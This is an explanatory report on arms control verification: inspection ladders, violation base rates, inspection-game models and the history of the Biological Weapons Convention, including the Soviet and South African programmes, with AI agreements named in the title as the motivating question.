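# Do states break treaties more often when no one can check? Verification, violation rates and what they imply for AI agreements

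## What is treaty verification, and what counts as a violation?

Treaty verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. The term belongs mainly to arms control, in which states agree by treaty to ban certain weapons or cap their numbers. Some of these treaties let foreign inspectors into factories and missile bases, while others leave governments to rely on little more than each other's word. People have long argued over whether an unchecked promise is worth having. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes the US arms control agency calling verification "the critical element" of arms control, and a Soviet statement warning against "carrying it to absurd lengths". People now have the same argument about proposals to limit the computing power used to train AI models.

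One way to study whether states break treaties more often when no one can check is to count how often they have broken treaties with and without verification. That count requires clear definitions of a few terms.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means gathering information that bears on a treaty obligation. Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is complying. Edward Ifft, a retired US official who helped run his country's inspection agency, makes the same distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution*, written in about 2005, and adds that governments make the judgment "at the political level". Enforcement is whatever other states do after an adverse judgment, ranging from a mild rebuke or the loss of a vote to sanctions and military action.

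SIPRI divides verification into stages. A sensor records an event, technicians process the data and analysts study it. Someone then judges whether the event was a violation, and officials decide how much it matters and how to respond. Often the evidence can establish only a probability that a violation occurred. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty of 1979, barred either side from raising the payload of an existing missile type by more than 5 per cent, and SIPRI suggested that the instruments of the day might detect a change that small with only about 50 per cent confidence. More sensitive monitoring catches more real violations but also raises more false alarms, in which innocent events look like breaches.

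Inspectors seldom decide whether a state has violated a treaty. According to Ifft, teams in the field under US–Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to keep their visits from turning into confrontations. He also writes that an international body may learn enough to say that a state is breaking a treaty, but can rarely certify that a state is complying, because its staff may have visited the wrong sites or come at the wrong time. In any count of violations, a clean inspection record is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than a finding of violation is of a breach.

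### The ladder of checking

Treaties differ in how much access a state must give, and some provide for no checking at all. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but has no inspectors and no reporting requirement.

At the next level, governments report on themselves and nobody checks the reports, as under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), parties should submit forms by 15 April each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. The parties agreed to do this in 1986, eleven years after the treaty took force, but the treaty's text does not require it. Ifft complained of a widespread failure to file. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations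 or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

National technical means are the satellites, seismographs, radars and listening posts that a state uses to watch another state from outside. The phrase first appeared in treaties in 1972. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the same 1985 study, notes that none of the treaties that used the phrase defined it. The Americans did not want to list their secret instruments, and the Soviets probably felt the same. But the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it.

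In routine inspections, foreign or international officials visit sites that a state has declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants this way and leaves tamper-proof cameras in many of them. Routine inspections don't cover undeclared sites, which a government should have reported but kept secret. Challenge inspections are meant to reach these sites by letting one party name a place it suspects, after which the accused state must let inspectors in.

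At the highest level of verification, inspectors stay on site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American officials spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile plant checking what came out. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) now have a permanent presence in Syria, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

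The ladder ranks access, which is only loosely related to what a watcher can learn. A satellite can count missile silos that no inspector has entered, while a visitor to a vaccine plant may be unable to tell defensive work from offensive work. SIPRI found it odd that diplomats call satellites "non-intrusive". It compared the watched state to a householder whose neighbours photograph his garden from the air, open his post and question his guests without setting foot on his property.

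### The main treaties

| Treaty | Bans or limits | In force | Parties | Means of checking | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | 1928 | About 145 | None | In force |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | 1963 | About 125 | None in the text; states use their own sensors | In force |
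| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Spread of nuclear weapons to further states | 1970 | About 190 | IAEA inspection, mainly of declared sites | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972 | 2 at signing | National technical means | Ended 2002, after US withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Development, production and possession of biological weapons | 1975 | 189 | Voluntary declarations | In force |
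| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1988 | 2 at signing | Inspection and continuous presence until 2001; national technical means | Ended 2019, after US withdrawal |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | 1990 | 2 at signing | Seismographs; on-site measurement | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons | 1997 | 193 | Declarations; routine and challenge inspection | In force |
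| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | 2011 | 2 | Inspection, data exchange, national technical means | Expired 5 February 2026 |

Sources differ by one on how many states belong to the BWC. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. UNODA gave 189 in April 2026, and its figure is safer because it also lists the eight states still outside: Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria, which have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel, which have not signed or ratified. The figure for the CWC comes from TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a report on the annual meeting of CWC members in November 2026.

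New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges twice a year, as SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* records, though the inspections stopped in March 2020 with the pandemic and never resumed. Russia offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the treaty expired without an American answer, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The offer was for one year and "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The two countries still had no successor treaty at the end of November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

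Besides treaties, governments make "politically binding" promises, which create no legal duty. Ifft observes that these promises are easier to negotiate, and that officials tend to think they need no rigorous verification.

### What counts as a violation

States accuse one another of violations ranging from late paperwork to the use of nerve gas. SIPRI arranged the possibilities on a six-step scale. The top step is a deliberate violation meant to increase a state's military power in ways the treaty was supposed to prevent, such as Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. The bottom step is a false alarm. The steps in between are acts against the spirit of an agreement, negligence, conduct that makes checking harder, and disputes over what the text means. SIPRI's example of negligence is a case revealed in 1975, in which CIA researchers had kept samples of toxins that President Nixon had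 ordered destroyed.

This report counts as a violation any deliberate breach of a treaty's central prohibition or limit. This definition is close to the top step of SIPRI's scale and to a "material breach" in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. It excludes missed deadlines, unpaid dues and disputes over wording. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, the English text uses "debris" and the equally authentic Russian text uses "osadki", which has a slightly different meaning. The US and Soviet governments repeatedly disagreed over whether Soviet tests had broken the rule.

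Ifft argues that tolerating small breaches can encourage large ones, and a definition this strict, which counts only large breaches, will miss those early signs. But he also concedes that minor violations are so common that a broader definition would count many countries as violators, including his own. A broader definition would also distort the comparison between checked and unchecked treaties, since a treaty with inspectors has far more procedures to get wrong. One government's continuous course of conduct under one treaty counts as one case, however many sites or attacks it involves.

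Each case carries one of three evidence grades. A violation is established if the state has admitted it, documents prove it, or an international body has found it. It is alleged if governments assert it and nobody has yet settled the matter. In November 2026, for example, the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine and asked for the OPCW to identify independently who was responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). A violation is disputed if credible analysts contest it. The grades make it possible to count the established cases alone, then add the alleged ones and see whether the answer changes.

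This report then records five facts about each case: when the breach began, when it became known, how it became known, how strong the evidence is, and what followed. A breach "became known" when a government or an international body first publicly alleged it, which may be years before it was proven. The detection lag is the time from the start of the breach to that first allegation.

Syria clearly violated the CWC. The treaty entered into force for Syria on 14 October 2013, and the government's first declaration of its stocks, due within 30 days, was incomplete, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. The breach therefore dates from late 2013. The sarin attack that killed more than 1,000 people near Damascus earlier that year was not a CWC violation, because Syria had not yet joined. Doubts about the declaration surfaced almost at once, and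 international investigators later concluded that the government had concealed parts of its programme and that its air force had used sarin and chlorine on civilians. The violation's grade is "established". The National reports that CWC members stripped Syria of its vote in 2021, the first time any member had lost its vote, and restored it in July 2026, after the fall of the Assad government.

The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is much harder to classify. Washington and Moscow each accused the other of testing bombs above the 150-kiloton limit. A deliberate test above that limit would certainly breach the treaty's central term, so the charge belongs in the record. But it has no start date, because nobody settled whether any test had exceeded the limit. The charges became public by the mid-1980s and rested on seismograph readings. As Ifft explains, the seismic signals were clear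 enough, but converting them into an explosive yield was difficult. SIPRI thought the charges on both sides may well have been false alarms. The treaty was also still unratified, so even a proven excess would have broken a political promise rather than a treaty in force. The case is therefore graded "disputed" and left out of any count of established violations. The two countries later agreed on better measurement, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

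Judgments about whether a state has violated a treaty can change. In 1985 SIPRI wrote that nobody had discovered a deliberate, militarily motivated violation in the history of US–Soviet arms control. It also accepted as plausible the official explanation that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, tracked objects in space. Moscow later admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and that its secret biological programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

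### Base rates and denominators

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as a starting point. Suppose a city has built 20 bridges and 12 opened late. A forecast for the next bridge can start at a 60 per cent chance of a late opening. If the next bridge is a footbridge, and only one of the city's five footbridges opened late, the narrower class gives 20 per cent. The footbridges are more like the new project, but there are so few that one more late opening among the five would have doubled the rate. Choosing between a broad and a narrow class is harder with treaties, because there are fewer of them and they differ more.

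A violation rate is the number of violations divided by something, so "states often cheat on unchecked treaties" has no definite meaning until the denominator is specified. For example, if exactly one party had broken each of New START and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the violation rate per party would be 50% for New START, which had two parties, and less than 1% for the BWC, which has more than 180.

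| Denominator | New START | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1 |
| Parties | 1 in 2 (50%) | 1 in 189 (0.5%) |
| Party-years | 1 in 30 (3.3%) | About 1 in 9,600 (0.01%) |

A party-year is one state's membership of one treaty for one year. New START had two parties for 15 years, which makes 30 party-years. The BWC has been in force for 51 years, and 189 parties over that whole time would make about 9,600. The true figure is lower because many states joined late. SIPRI listed only 101 parties in 1985. Even so, with the same imaginary record, the two treaties look equally bad by the first measure but differ by a factor of hundreds by the last.

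Violation rates can be calculated per treaty, per party or per party-year, and each can mislead. Counting by treaty makes large agreements look worse than they are, because one cheat among 189 members marks the whole treaty as broken. Counting by party ignores time, so a state that complied for 50 years counts the same as one that joined last spring. Counting by party-year corrects for both problems, and researchers already use a similar unit. *AMC Data*, from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, charts arms control commitments per country-year. But party-years make a treaty look more effective than it is if many of its members never had the means or the wish to build the weapon in question. A breach that lasts 20 years could also count as either one violation or 20 party-years of violation, and the rates here count it once, at its onset.

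## Why would inspection change behaviour, and why do many treaties lack it?

A government thinking of breaking a treaty can weigh what it would gain by cheating unnoticed against what it would lose if other states found out. Inspection can change its behaviour by making discovery more likely. Simple algebra shows how likely discovery must be to deter cheating.

### The deterrence threshold

Let g be the gain from undetected cheating, c the penalty if other states catch the cheat, and p the probability that they do. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth, on average,

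(1 − p)g − pc.

A state that cares only about this average will comply when it is zero or less, which happens when

p ≥ g/(g + c).

Suppose a government gains g = 1 from cheating if undetected and suffers a penalty of c = 4 if caught. The threshold, above which cheating is no longer worthwhile, is then a 20 per cent chance of detection. At 10 per cent, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a calculating government would cheat. At 30 per cent, it is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the government would comply. Detection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain. But if the gain were 4 and the penalty 1, the threshold would be 80 per cent, which is much harder for any monitoring system to reach.

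The penalty deters cheating only if other states impose it. If they punish half of the violations they detect and let the cheat keep its gain in the other half, the chance of detection needed for deterrence doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. A state with an ally on the Security Council may therefore need much closer monitoring than a state without one.

The chance of detection, p, is rarely zero, even under a treaty with no inspectors. A defector, a satellite photograph or an intercepted telephone call can expose a secret programme. If a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a government, one that puts the risk at 25 per cent will comply without inspections. Inspectors who visit only declared sites, meanwhile, may add little to the chance of finding an undeclared one. The presence of inspectors is therefore only a rough guide to p, and deterrence depends on what the government considering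 cheating believes p to be.

### When the inspector also chooses

The calculation so far uses a fixed chance of detection. But inspections cost money and use up goodwill, and an inspector who expects to find nothing may not inspect. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the mathematical study of this problem to work on arms control in the 1960s. In an inspection game, one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to violate.

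Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by k, a missed violation lowers it by a larger amount L, and an inspection always finds any violation. Each cell below gives the inspector's payoff and then the state's.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −k, 0 | −k, −c |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −L, g |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the state cheats, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

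For the inspector, that probability is g/(g + c), the same threshold as before. To find the state's, let q be the probability that it violates. Inspecting costs k, while staying at home costs L with probability q. The inspector is indifferent when qL = k, so the equilibrium violation rate is

q = k/L.

Both results also follow from the general formulas that von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives for games of this shape.

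In this model, the penalty c does not affect the violation rate. Suppose that k is 1 and L is 20, so the state violates 5 per cent of the time. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspector needs to inspect only 10 per cent of the time instead of 20, but the state violates just as often. To reduce cheating, inspections must become cheaper or the inspector must have more to lose from missing a violation.

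Real inspections also miss violations. If an inspection finds a violation only with probability d, the inspector has to inspect more often to reach the same threshold, and the required probability becomes g/(g + c) divided by d. With a threshold of 0.2, that is 40 per cent of the time when d is 0.5 and 25 per cent when d is 0.8. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, described this as a paradox of information, because inspectors will use better technology less often. Better technology still reduces violations. The violation rate is now k/(dL), which falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent in the same example. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of how well a treaty is checked.

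Inspectors may also prefer not to find violations. Von Stengel, following a 1966 model by the mathematician Michael Maschler, assumes that discovering a violation hurts both the inspector and the violator, because it means the inspection regime has failed. If discovery lowers the inspector's payoff by 10 in the example with perfect inspections, the gain from catching a violation falls from 20 to 10, and the equilibrium violation rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

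These percentages should not be taken literally, because governments don't decide at random whether to build a nuclear weapon, and neither side knows the other's payoffs exactly. The violation rate makes more sense as the share of opportunities to cheat, across many sites or states, that somebody takes. Its exact value matters less than the general point that an inspector who is free to relax will tend to do so when cheating looks unlikely.

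### Committing to a schedule

The result changes if the inspector can make a binding promise. Suppose it announces that it will inspect with a probability of 21 per cent, lets a random device that both sides can check decide each case, and keeps to the result. With the original penalty of 4, the expected value of cheating is 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05, so the state complies. The inspector's average loss, counting both inspections and missed violations, falls from 1 without the promise to 0.21 with it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. It induces legal behaviour, which *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes as the ideal. Under a binding promise, harsher penalties become useful again because they let the inspector secure full compliance with fewer inspections.

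A promise to inspect is hard to keep because the inspector must go on paying for visits even when it expects to find no violations. An international agency with a routine programme and its own budget can probably do this more easily than a government that has to justify each trip.

A fixed quota of inspections creates a further difficulty, because the inspected state can count how many remain. In von Stengel's longer game, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the state complies until the inspections run out, then violates whenever it wants to. The inspector should therefore tend to save inspections for later. With one inspection to use over three years, and a penalty four times the gain, von Stengel's formula gives a one-in-seven chance of using it in each of the first two years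 and a five-in-seven chance of using it in the third. He suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection and let a public random device choose the dates.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspectors cost little compared with weapons, yet many treaties do without them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors might learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a military base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure the other side that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state being inspected.

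In their model, one state could arm in secret and another state watches it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can pass on part of that saving as a reward for restraint. The first state will keep the agreement if

(chance that cheating comes to light) × (value of the reward) ≥ (expected gain from arming) − (cost of trying).

This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, beyond which the watching state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If spies and satellites provide the minimum, the two states can make a "closed" deal with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal with inspectors, which is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. So if inspection gave away no other secrets,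 some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was.

Iraq shows how inspections can fail when they also threaten the regime being inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Proof required inspecting his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

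Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and a country with conscription could expand its army at short notice. Checking those forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they would have exposed how few weapons and supplies it had. In 1933 British ministers worried that inspections would show France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, that the guarantee was worth little.

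The INF Treaty's negotiators overcame the same obstacle. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections on their own soil either. The final arrangement gave inspectors continuous access to one missile plant, where a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' objections stemmed more from bureaucratic excess and incompetence than from any real danger.

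Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Given the internal documents, it is hard to dismiss the security worries as an excuse. The claim that enough openness would have settled the Iraqi dispute is weaker, because their evidence that a thorough search was practical comes from the Iraq Survey Group. That group worked after an invasion had removed the government that was obstructing inspectors. We can only guess whether any peacetime inspection would have satisfied Washington.

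### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Two features of a technology help explain how severe this trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors have to get closer to see the difference. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used everywhere, inspectors are likely to see other secrets while examining it.

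| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements face few technical obstacles | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements rely on outside observation or restrict where inspectors go |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements need intrusive inspection, and states can accept it | Modern biotechnology, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: usually no agreement, or one without inspectors |

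Nuclear plants show why it matters how closely a technology is integrated with the rest of a country's military. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear sites tend to be separate from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with American officials in 1967, they worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but they raised no wider military danger. They also recognised that inspection could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

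Anti-satellite weapons were much harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that disclosing information through inspection could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

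A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1962 American intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. Two years later, talks on freezing missile numbers failed after the Soviet Union rejected inspections. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos while the space rockets stood on large open pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreements that followed, but changes in the rockets also helped.

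These categories are rough. Chemical weapons have a narrow military use, but the chemical industry supplies most of the economy, so companies pressed for limits on inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. Biological weapons matter more for comparing violation rates, because states banned them without inspectors and cheating is unusually easy to disguise in this field.

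### Treaties that require little

Some treaties lack verification because hardly any state wants to break them. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance may only show that states have promised to do what they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties most of the time and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

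The deterrence threshold leads to the same conclusion. If a state gains nothing by cheating, g and the threshold are both zero, and the state complies whether or not anyone is watching.

But an undemanding promise can become demanding later. A government may renounce a weapon it has no use for, then find 20 years later that a new enemy or technique has made the weapon attractive. A treaty's depth at signing is therefore an imperfect guide to how tempted its members will be to break it later.

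### Who inspects whom

Treaties with verification also differ in who does the checking. Two papers use the Uppsala arms control database to study 99 arrangements for verifying compliance in agreements made between 1959 and 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) counts 33 treaties, while *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 31 agreements. The discrepancy does not affect the percentages, because both papers use the same 99 arrangements.

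| Who inspects | Bilateral arrangements (61) | Multilateral arrangements (38) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body | 5% | 47% |

In the multilateral 47 per cent, 26 per cent created a new body and 21 per cent used an existing one. Two governments can send teams to each other's bases, as the Americans and Soviets did under the INF Treaty, but inspecting each other in pairs would be difficult for nearly 200 governments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

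International bodies also check compliance differently from states inspecting each other. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies conduct 9 of the 13 verifications that follow a challenge, though they run only 21 per cent of all arrangements. They tend to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other concentrate on particular items. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international bodies use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. But all 10 promises not to interfere with national technical means, and all 7 bans on concealment from them, are in bilateral treaties.

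The database describes how treaties arrange verification, so these figures cannot show which arrangement prevents more cheating, but they do show that the type of inspector depends heavily on the number of parties. Simply comparing American–Soviet missile treaties with the Biological Weapons Convention would therefore mix the effect of inspection with the effect of having only two members, both heavily armed rivals.

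### How selection skews the comparison

States choose which treaties include inspection, for reasons that also affect how likely a violation is. Treaties with and without inspection therefore differ before any inspector arrives, and this selection effect makes comparing their violation rates misleading. The difference in rates would be a fair estimate of what inspection does if states assigned inspectors to treaties at random.

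| How the treaties differ | Effect on a simple comparison |
|---|---|
| Governments insist on inspection where cheating would pay most | Makes verification look less useful than it is |
| Treaties that require little often have no inspectors, and states keep them anyway | Makes verification look less useful than it is |
| Some treaties need no inspectors because outsiders can easily see a breach, as with battleships | Makes inspection look less useful than it is |
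| Many verified treaties bind only two rivals that both have the weapons, while unverified ones often have many members with no wish to cheat | Makes verification look less useful, if the count is by party or party-year |
| Technologies that are easy to disguise and widely used tend to get promises without inspectors | Makes verification look more useful than it is |
| Governments that plan to cheat avoid strict inspection and sign weaker promises | Makes verification look more useful than it is |

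The last effect is less certain than it may seem, because Iraq resisted inspection after it had stopped its programmes. The number of rows on each side doesn't settle the overall direction either, since one strong effect could outweigh several weak ones. If verified treaties have fewer violations, part of the gap may come from the easily disguised technologies that unverified treaties cover. Inspection may have prevented a good deal of cheating even if the rates are equal, because inspectors tend to go where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

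Comparing treaties on similar technologies removes some of these differences. Studying one treaty before and after its inspections change removes more, because the weapon and most of the members stay the same. But governments often tighten inspection after a scandal, when would-be cheats may already have become more cautious.

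## What happened under the Biological Weapons Convention?

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, was violating it from the day it took effect. South Africa violated it in the 1980s, and the United States says that Russia and North Korea are violating it now. Most other members seem to have complied, though no organization is responsible for checking.

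### Why the treaty has no inspectors

British officials wrote the early drafts of the convention and doubted from the start that anyone could verify a ban. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes a British minister who told negotiators in 1968 that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense of the term. In 1969 Britain proposed, as a partial substitute, that the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, which did most of the later negotiating, dropped that idea and sent complaints straight to the Security Council, where both had a veto.

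Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors throughout the disarmament talks of the 1950s and 1960s, so it would probably not have signed a treaty that required them. Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had closed the American offensive programme in November 1969, on advice that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. In terms of the deterrence threshold, American officials thought the gain from cheating was small. But UNIDIR names the American programme and the Soviet one as the only two known to have been capable of causing mass casualties.

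Inspection would also have been hard to design, as Tucker explains in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, a briefing from about 2002. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but only a small amount of a biological one. Sarin has no peaceful use, whereas laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines, and doctors use botulinum toxin as a medicine. The convention therefore bans only "types and quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so judging compliance may mean judging a government's intentions. A modern plant can grow a militarily useful quantity of germs in days and flush every trace from its tanks in hours. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves, but living organisms multiply, so there is no fixed amount to account for.

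### The Soviet programme

The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and Soviet leaders greatly expanded the work after signing the convention. A secret decree of 1973 led to the creation of Biopreparat, an agency that ran apparently civilian institutes and factories. Some of them did make vaccines and antibiotics, which gave the agency legitimate work to show visitors. Its scientists also bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and its engineers built plants that could produce tonnes of germs in wartime.

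Most of the figures come from former insiders. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, said it had some 40 sites and more than 30,000 staff in the late 1980s, and that the whole programme, including the military's own laboratories, employed about 60,000 people. He also said a factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to start. Nobody has confirmed these numbers exactly, but the factory existed, because Kazakhstan showed it to American officials in the 1990s and the United States paid to dismantle it.

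Soviet officials reportedly suspected that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. There were no inspectors in either country, so the United States could not easily show that it was real.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and in 1988 they presented that explanation to scientists in the United States. The KGB had removed the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. In 1994 the team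 concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory. Meselson had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, when he could not investigate on site.

Defectors revealed far more than the outbreak had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the agency's work. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Its members saw equipment for testing clouds of germs and left convinced that the programme was offensive, although their hosts denied it. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

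President Boris Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, civilian ones first and then military ones. Western teams saw several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams toured American and British plants, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the visits stopped. The U.S. State Department (2025) says in its annual arms control compliance report that Russia's key military laboratories are still closed to outsiders.

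The detection lag depends on what counts as discovery. The convention entered into force on 26 March 1975. American officials publicly questioned the Sverdlovsk outbreak five years later, in March 1980, but did not allege that a national programme existed. The first formal accusation came in a report to Congress in January 1984, which gives a lag of about 8.8 years. SIPRI remained unconvinced in 1985. Yeltsin's admission came 17 years after the breach began.

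### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa ratified the convention in 1975, so Project Coast, the programme it began in 1981 under an army doctor named Wouter Basson, counts as a violation by a party. Scientists at a front company near Pretoria grew anthrax, cholera and other germs, and witnesses later described cigarettes and chocolates laced with poison for use by assassins. The programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one and seems to have produced no battlefield arsenal. Britain and the United States complained privately in 1994, but most of the detail came out only at hearings of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998, about 17 years after the programme began. By then the programme had closed and the apartheid government was gone.

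The documents and testimony are strong enough to grade the violation as established, although a court acquitted Basson in 2002 of criminal charges that included murder. South African officials said the project was defensive, but the poisoned chocolates are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Iraq had a larger programme, but it was not yet a party when it built its weapons. It signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it only in June 1991, after the Security Council called on it to do so at the end of the Gulf War. By the end of 1990, Iraq had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded some into bombs and missile warheads. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the main prohibitions. A count of violations by parties therefore excludes most of what people describe as Iraq's violation of the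 BWC.

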